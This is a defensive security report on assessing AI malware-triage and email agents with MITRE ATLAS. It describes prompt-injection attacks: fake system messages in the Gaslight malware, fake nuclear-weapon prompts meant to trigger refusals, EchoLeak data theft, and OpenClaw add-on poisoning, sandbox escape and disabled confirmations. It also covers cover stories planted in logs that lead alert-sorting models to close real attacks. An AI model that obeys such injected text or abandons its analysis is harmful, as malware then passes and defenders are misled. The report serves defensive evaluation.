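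The program contains 38 fake system messages aimed at AI tools that triage suspicious files. The messages falsely report expired tokens, a shortage of memory, a full disk, repeated failures and, in some cases, security flaws. The text around them imitates the markers that such a tool uses to separate its instructions from the file it is analyzing. If the trick works, the model mistakes the messages for reports from its own system and gives up, cuts the analysis short or refuses to continue.

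To succeed, Skynet had to make the model give a specific false answer, whereas Gaslight only has to make it stop, which may be easier. How much the attackers gain depends on what the tool does with an unfinished analysis. If it passes the file to a human analyst, the defender loses some time, but if it treats the lack of a finding as a clean result, the malware gets through.

SentinelLABS doesn't report testing the messages on any AI tool, so their success rate is unknown. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal failed to detect the file when SentinelLABS wrote about it, but the messages target language models, so this isn't evidence that they work. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) nonetheless states as fact that the malware causes AI tools to misread files or abandon their analysis. ATLAS's July 2026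 file has no entry for Gaslight.

### Attempts to trigger a refusal

Other malware authors have tried to exploit the safety training of language models. They add a fake request for help with something like a nuclear weapon, hoping a model will refuse to process the whole file. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported one such campaign in June. In August, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (Markovic, 2026) described the same trick in a malicious script. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) covers a version hidden in a code comment. SentinelLABS also mentions leaked Shai-Hulud malware code containing a string intended to stop Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, from analysing it.

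According to Ferreira's headline, scanners skip the malicious code. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) is more cautious about a similar text. The text could cause a refusal or a premature verdict in a weak system that feeds the start of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted, but it doesn't defeat conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching how a program behaves. The trick therefore mainly threatens products that let a language model decide first and skip the other checks if it finds nothing.

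By October 2026 there were enough of these attempts to survey, and *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) did so for Cisco's Talos security group, calling them "AI-analysis evasion". Attackers are clearly interested in the method, but the July file contains no case in which injected text got malware past a security product.

ATLAS has many cases in which prompt injection worked on products that read untrusted material. In EchoLeak (AML.CS0059), researchers at Aim Labs sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot search a user's data and leak it, without the user opening the message. The attack got past several protections, including defences against prompt injection. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that criminals used it. An AI security tool that reads email and has access to company data could have a similar weakness.

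### What the cases can and can't support

All five exercises against security products worked, at least on a stand-in, while none of the three incidents was a clear success for the attacker. The way cases get into ATLAS could produce this difference by itself, so the pattern doesn't show that real attacks on these products usually fail.

Researchers have little reason to publish an exercise in which the product held up, so the exercises over-represent successful attacks. The incidents probably under-represent them, because a file that a detector catches produces an alert that someone can investigate, whereas a file that it misses may leave no trace. A company that discovers a successful attack may also prefer to keep quiet about it.

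The effect can be large. Suppose attackers make 2,000 attempts and half of them work. If defenders find and publish 1% of the failures but only 0.1% of the successes, the public will see ten failures and one success. The apparent success rate will be about 9%, when the true rate is 50%. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so nobody can correct the record for this bias.

Contributors' interests also shape the collection. Four of the 68 cases concern one AI assistant, OpenClaw, and all four date from a ten-day period in early 2026. Five of the 50 exercises come from one security blog, Embrace the Red. The OpenClaw cases may be accurate and useful, but they can't show that it is more dangerous than an assistant nobody has written about.

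Other collections have the same problem. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks in which criminals or spies used AI, or probably did. It warns that its figures show what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened. It also grades the evidence for each attack, and labels only 146 as confirmed. ATLAS grades techniques but not cases, so it gives the unsourced VirusTotal record the same standing as the Skynet record, which readers can check against a detailed technical report.

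A single case can still establish that an attack is possible. One successful exercise showed that keeping a detector's model on a remote server doesn't prevent evasion. Skynet shows that at least one malware author had thought of prompt injection by June 2025. Neither case indicates how often a defender should expect such an attack or how often it would work.

Case studies can also serve as scripts for tests. MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project has begun to develop ways of re-enacting attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Testers could use the same approach to check how a particular security tool responds to text like Gaslight's, including whether it treats a file as safe when the analysis stops before finishing.

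## Using ATLAS to judge whether an AI security tool adds risk

MITRE doesn't publish a procedure for deciding whether to install an AI security tool, and there seems to be no public assessment of such a product based on ATLAS. The closest documented uses concern an AI assistant and some open-source AI projects. A defender can still build an assessment around the catalogue in six steps:

1. List everything the tool reads and everything it may do.
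2. Select the ATLAS techniques that those inputs and permissions make possible.
3. Rank the techniques by maturity and by whether a case study resembles the tool.
4. Test the tool against the highest-ranked techniques.
5. Add mitigations and repeat the tests.
6. Compare the expected harm with the tool to the expected harm without it.

ATLAS is most useful for selecting and ranking techniques. It also supplies test material and a list of mitigations, but it offers very little for the final comparison.

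### From inputs and permissions to techniques

Suppose a company is considering an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. The agent reads messages and attachments, looks up earlier cases, and can delete emails or cut a laptop off from the network. Each ability points to particular entries in ATLAS:

| What the tool does | Techniques to consider |
| --- | --- |
| Scores files or messages with a classifier | Evasion (AML.T0015), crafted inputs (AML.T0043) |
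| Reads emails, files or logs with a language model | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) |
| Learns from user reports or shared malware samples | Training data poisoning (AML.T0020) |
| Looks up earlier cases or threat reports | RAG poisoning (AML.T0070) |
| Remembers facts between sessions | Context poisoning (AML.T0080) |
| Deletes, sends or blocks things | Tool invocation (AML.T0053), data theft (AML.T0086), data destruction (AML.T0101) |
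| Connects to other companies' tools | Poisoned tools (AML.T0010.005, AML.T0110) |

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is a worked example of these first two steps. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that can act on a user's computer and accounts. Its community identified five trust boundaries, points where less trusted material enters a more trusted part of the system. One is between the agent and the web pages it fetches, and another is between the agent and the add-ons it installs. The community also traced six data flows and sorted the threats by ATLAS tactic.

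### Ranking, and the OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on OpenClaw, all by security researchers:

- One researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read stored credentials and, by typing into the chat, get the agent to run commands with full control of its container (the isolated environment it runs in).
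- Others hid a malicious prompt in an add-on and put it in a public registry. They exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the add-on look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- Another built a link that took over the user's machine after one click. The attack changed the agent's configuration and escaped its sandbox, and an attacker could then turn off requests for the user's confirmation.
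- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put an injection in a web page. It made the agent run a script that planted instructions in later system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands.

MITRE combined the four attacks in one graph and looked for recurring steps. Common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the steps that attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". If a defender blocks a step that several routes share, all of those routes fail. For the email agent, an injection might arrive in a message, an attachment or an old case, but the attacker still needs the agent to delete or send something, so limiting those actions covers all three routes.

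Four attacks are limited evidence of which techniques are common. A chokepoint is also useful only if the defender can block it. MITRE's report listed the mitigations for one of the recurring steps, changes to the agent's configuration, as still under investigation.

The report also treats maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", but a single incident is enough for a grade of "realized", so the grades are limited evidence of likelihood. They can also change quickly. In February MITRE graded data destruction through an agent's tools as "demonstrated", and by July the grade was "realized". ATLAS now has a maturity filter, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise threats. The filter gives a reasonable first ordering, but a close match with a case study should usually count for more. EchoLeak, for instance, used an email to make an assistant leak company data, so indirect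 injection is an obvious first test for the email agent, although MITRE grades the technique only as "demonstrated".

### Testing the tool

Testers could start with the chatbot attacks that MITRE's Secure AI project has begun to re-enact. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the project's code uses Ansible, a tool that automates the setup of computer systems, so testers can run the same attack against different models. As of May 2026, the project planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for emulating attacks. Testers would need to adapt the attacks somewhat for a security tool, because the injection has to arrive inside a file, an email or a log entry.

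A test should also cover the steps of an attack that happen outside the model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques and taking those outside steps, such as stealing passwords, from ATT&CK. For the email agent, one chain might start with a stolen employee account, continue with a prompt injection in an internal message, and end with the agent deleting evidence.

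Testers need to record separately how often the attack hides something the tool would have caught and how often it makes the tool do harm. They should let the attacker adapt to the tool's responses, because defences that did well against fixed lists of attacks did badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

### Mitigations: limiting what the model may decide

The best evidence on mitigations for this kind of tool comes from a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which modelled the infrastructure of a very large technology company and ran 26 types of attack against it. Ordinary detectors raised alerts, and a language model decided which to close before human analysts saw them.

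The model removed 90% of the false alarms in its input, but it also left 31% to 44% of the attacks there with no open alert. That share rose when attackers wrote cover stories into log fields they controlled. An alert-sorting model can therefore add risk even if nobody attacks the model itself, because it discards attacks that the detectors had already found.

Canale then restricted the model with a fixed policy. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was very confident. In three simulated worlds, the complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model, Gemini 4, erased none of the 25 attacks it had to judge, and an adaptive attacker failed in all seven attempts to get an attack erased.

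This is encouraging, but a true success rate above 30% could still produce seven failures in a row. In three new worlds, the system found 57% of attacks and the model erased four. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held out when tuning it. The simulation also assumed that every system keeps complete logs, so its good results are best cases.

A company should repeat its tests after each model update. When Canale trained a small model further with reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), the share of alerts for unfamiliar attack types that the model closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%.

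### The inputs ATLAS lacks

To compare having the tool with not having it, a defender needs to know how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and how much the tool helps. The technique records in MITRE's July 2026 file have no field for any of these. *CORTEX*, a 2025 proposal for scoring AI risks, cites a similar criticism from Hamon and colleagues, who say ATLAS is strong as threat intelligence but lacks a way to rank risks or weight them by impact. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests ranking threats by impact using a separate classification of harms, such as the one from the research centre CSET. That could help a company think of possible harms, but their size depends on the company and on what it lets the tool do.

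People who use ATLAS for assessments therefore add their own ratings. OpenClaw's community rated each threat's likelihood and impact in words and combined them into a risk level. This involves a lot of judgement. Their draft gives two threats the same high likelihood and medium impact, but rates the risk of one as "medium" and the other as "high".

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tried to make the process more consistent. They write that ATLAS "is not an assessment pipeline", and they built one on top of it. An assessor inspects a project's files and scores each security control from 0 to 3. A human-made mapping links the controls to ATLAS mitigations, and fixed rules then give each technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3. The assessor sets each technique's impact separately.

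Huang and colleagues applied this to five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as if a selected group of controls were at full strength. In KServe, software for running AI models, the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine. The risk from the worst technique didn't change, because the controls that mattered for it weren't in the selected group.

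This method makes assessments easier to repeat and check. But Huang and colleagues state that their levels aren't probabilities. The levels show which defences a project has, and the rules rest on the assumption that more of a linked mitigation never makes an attack easier. Neither measures how well the mitigation works, which is the main uncertainty for prompt injection.

### Measuring the benefit

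A defender has to estimate the tool's benefit from trials. One of the more careful trials tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without the agent. Analysts without it caught 79% of malicious emails, while those with it caught 88% and found up to 6.5 times as many per minute. These figures assume that analysts review only the emails the agent flags, which is how the product works.

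The 88% applies to a sample of 93 emails, only 11 of them malicious, on which the agent made no mistakes. Bono also calculated results for an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right about 80% of those it flags, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples. In that case analysts caught 70% of malicious emails, not significantly different from the 79% without the agent, but they still worked much faster and raised fewer false alarms. The trial is therefore good evidence that the agent saves time, but weaker evidence that it reduces missed attacks.

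Bono is a Microsoft employee, and nobody attacked the agent during the trial. But one part of the trial is relevant to what would happen after a successful attack. Bono gave some malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. A company that relies on human review to catch the agent's mistakes should therefore expect reviewers to do worse than they would on their own.

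In another study of more than 140 analysts, those with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025). The Alliance, an industry group, ran the study with Dropzone AI, which sells this kind of AI tool.

### A worked example

The following model is a simple illustration. It doesn't come from ATLAS or from any of the studies above, and its numbers are invented. It concerns a tool that looks for malicious files:

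- **m0** is the share of malicious files that the company misses without the tool.
- **m1** is the share it misses with the tool when nobody attacks the tool.
- **q** is the share of malicious files that contain an attack on the tool.
- **s** is the chance that such an attack hides a file the tool would have caught.

Without attacks, the company catches 1 − m1 of the malicious files. Attacks hide a share qs of those, so the company now misses

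m1 + qs(1 − m1).

The tool reduces missed files only if this is less than m0, which means that

qs < (m0 − m1) / (1 − m1).

If m0 is 0.20 and m1 is 0.10, the limit is about 0.11. The tool would still help if a tenth of malicious files carried an attack on it and every attack worked. If a fifth of them carried one, the tool would help only if fewer than about 56% of the attacks worked.

For a tool that only gives verdicts, this is fairly reassuring. A tool that can act needs another term, qhL, where **h** is the chance that an attack makes the tool do harm and **L** is the size of that harm, measured in missed files. Suppose that q is 0.1, s is 0.5 and L is 20, so that one harmful action is as bad as missing 20 malicious files:

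| Expected harm per malicious file | No tool | Tool, h = 0.01 | Tool, h = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed files | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Harmful actions by the tool | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.165 | 0.245 |
| Net risk | – | −0.035 | +0.045 |

The tool catches the same number of files in both cases, but it reduces total harm in one and increases it in the other. It breaks even at h = 0.0275, or 2.75%. It is hard to show by testing that the true rate is below this. Even if 100 independent attacks all fail to make the tool do harm, the rate could still be about 2.95% at the 95% confidence level. Removing the tool's permission to take the harmful action would be easier than proving that attackers can't trigger it.

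Bono's results show how much depends on m0 and m1. If we treat emails like files, his 79% and 88% give an m0 of 0.21 and an m1 of 0.12, so the limit on qs is about 0.10. With the less accurate agent, m1 is 0.30, so the tool wouldn't reduce missed emails even if nobody attacked it.

The model leaves out false alarms, the price of the tool and the value of saved time, all of which could change the decision. It also leaves out human review, which might catch some hidden files or stop some harmful actions. It treats all missed files as equally bad, although attackers may save their best methods for the most damaging files. It also holds q and s constant, but a method that works is likely to spread. Poisoning needs separate treatment because it can raise m1 for every file, including those with no attack on the tool.

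### Criticism of ATLAS's coverage

An assessment that starts from ATLAS can miss attacks that the catalogue lacks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) compared ATLAS with several alternatives. It gave ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools and a "Partial" for supply chains. It gave its own framework a "Yes" in all seven categories.

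The "No" was too harsh on tools even then, because MITRE had added techniques for AI agents that September. ATLAS now also has separate entries for poisoned agent tools. Some of Cisco's other criticisms are fair. ATLAS relies mainly on documented attacks, so it's a poor guide to new ones, and it lists mitigations without prescribing which ones an organisation should adopt. Unlike Cisco's framework, it doesn't cover harmful content, but that matters little when deciding whether to buy a malware detector.

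ATLAS includes tactics for command and control and for lateral movement. MITRE's data file gives their creation dates as April 2024 and October 2025, respectively. A Cloud Security Alliance draft from March 2026 was therefore out of date when it claimed that ATLAS excludes them.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They used generative AI to produce about 1,700 possible threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. An expert reviewed the output, and the final list had 193 threats. They scored 16 frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale. ATLAS covered 52.8% of the threats, but only 9.8% strongly. The Agentic Security Initiative, from the software security group OWASP, covered the most, at 65.3%.

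Nguyen and colleagues instructed the AI to look for threats that differ from those already documented for single AI models, so the list leaves out much of what ATLAS was built to cover. Some items aren't attacks, such as agents storing user feedback in separate databases, which makes common complaints harder to spot. The scores are therefore a reason to look beyond ATLAS if a security product uses several cooperating agents, but they don't mean that ATLAS misses half of the attacks on an ordinary AI security tool.

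A vendor's claim to cover most ATLAS techniques can also overstate what its product stops, because a technique can take many forms and the vendor may count it as covered after stopping only one. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense found this problem with ATT&CK in a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon. High coverage of techniques hid gaps in which forms of each technique the detection rules caught, and in how robust and precise the rules were. A buyer shown similar coverage figures for ATLAS should ask which forms of each attack the vendor tested, how often those attacks succeeded, and whether the attacker could adapt.
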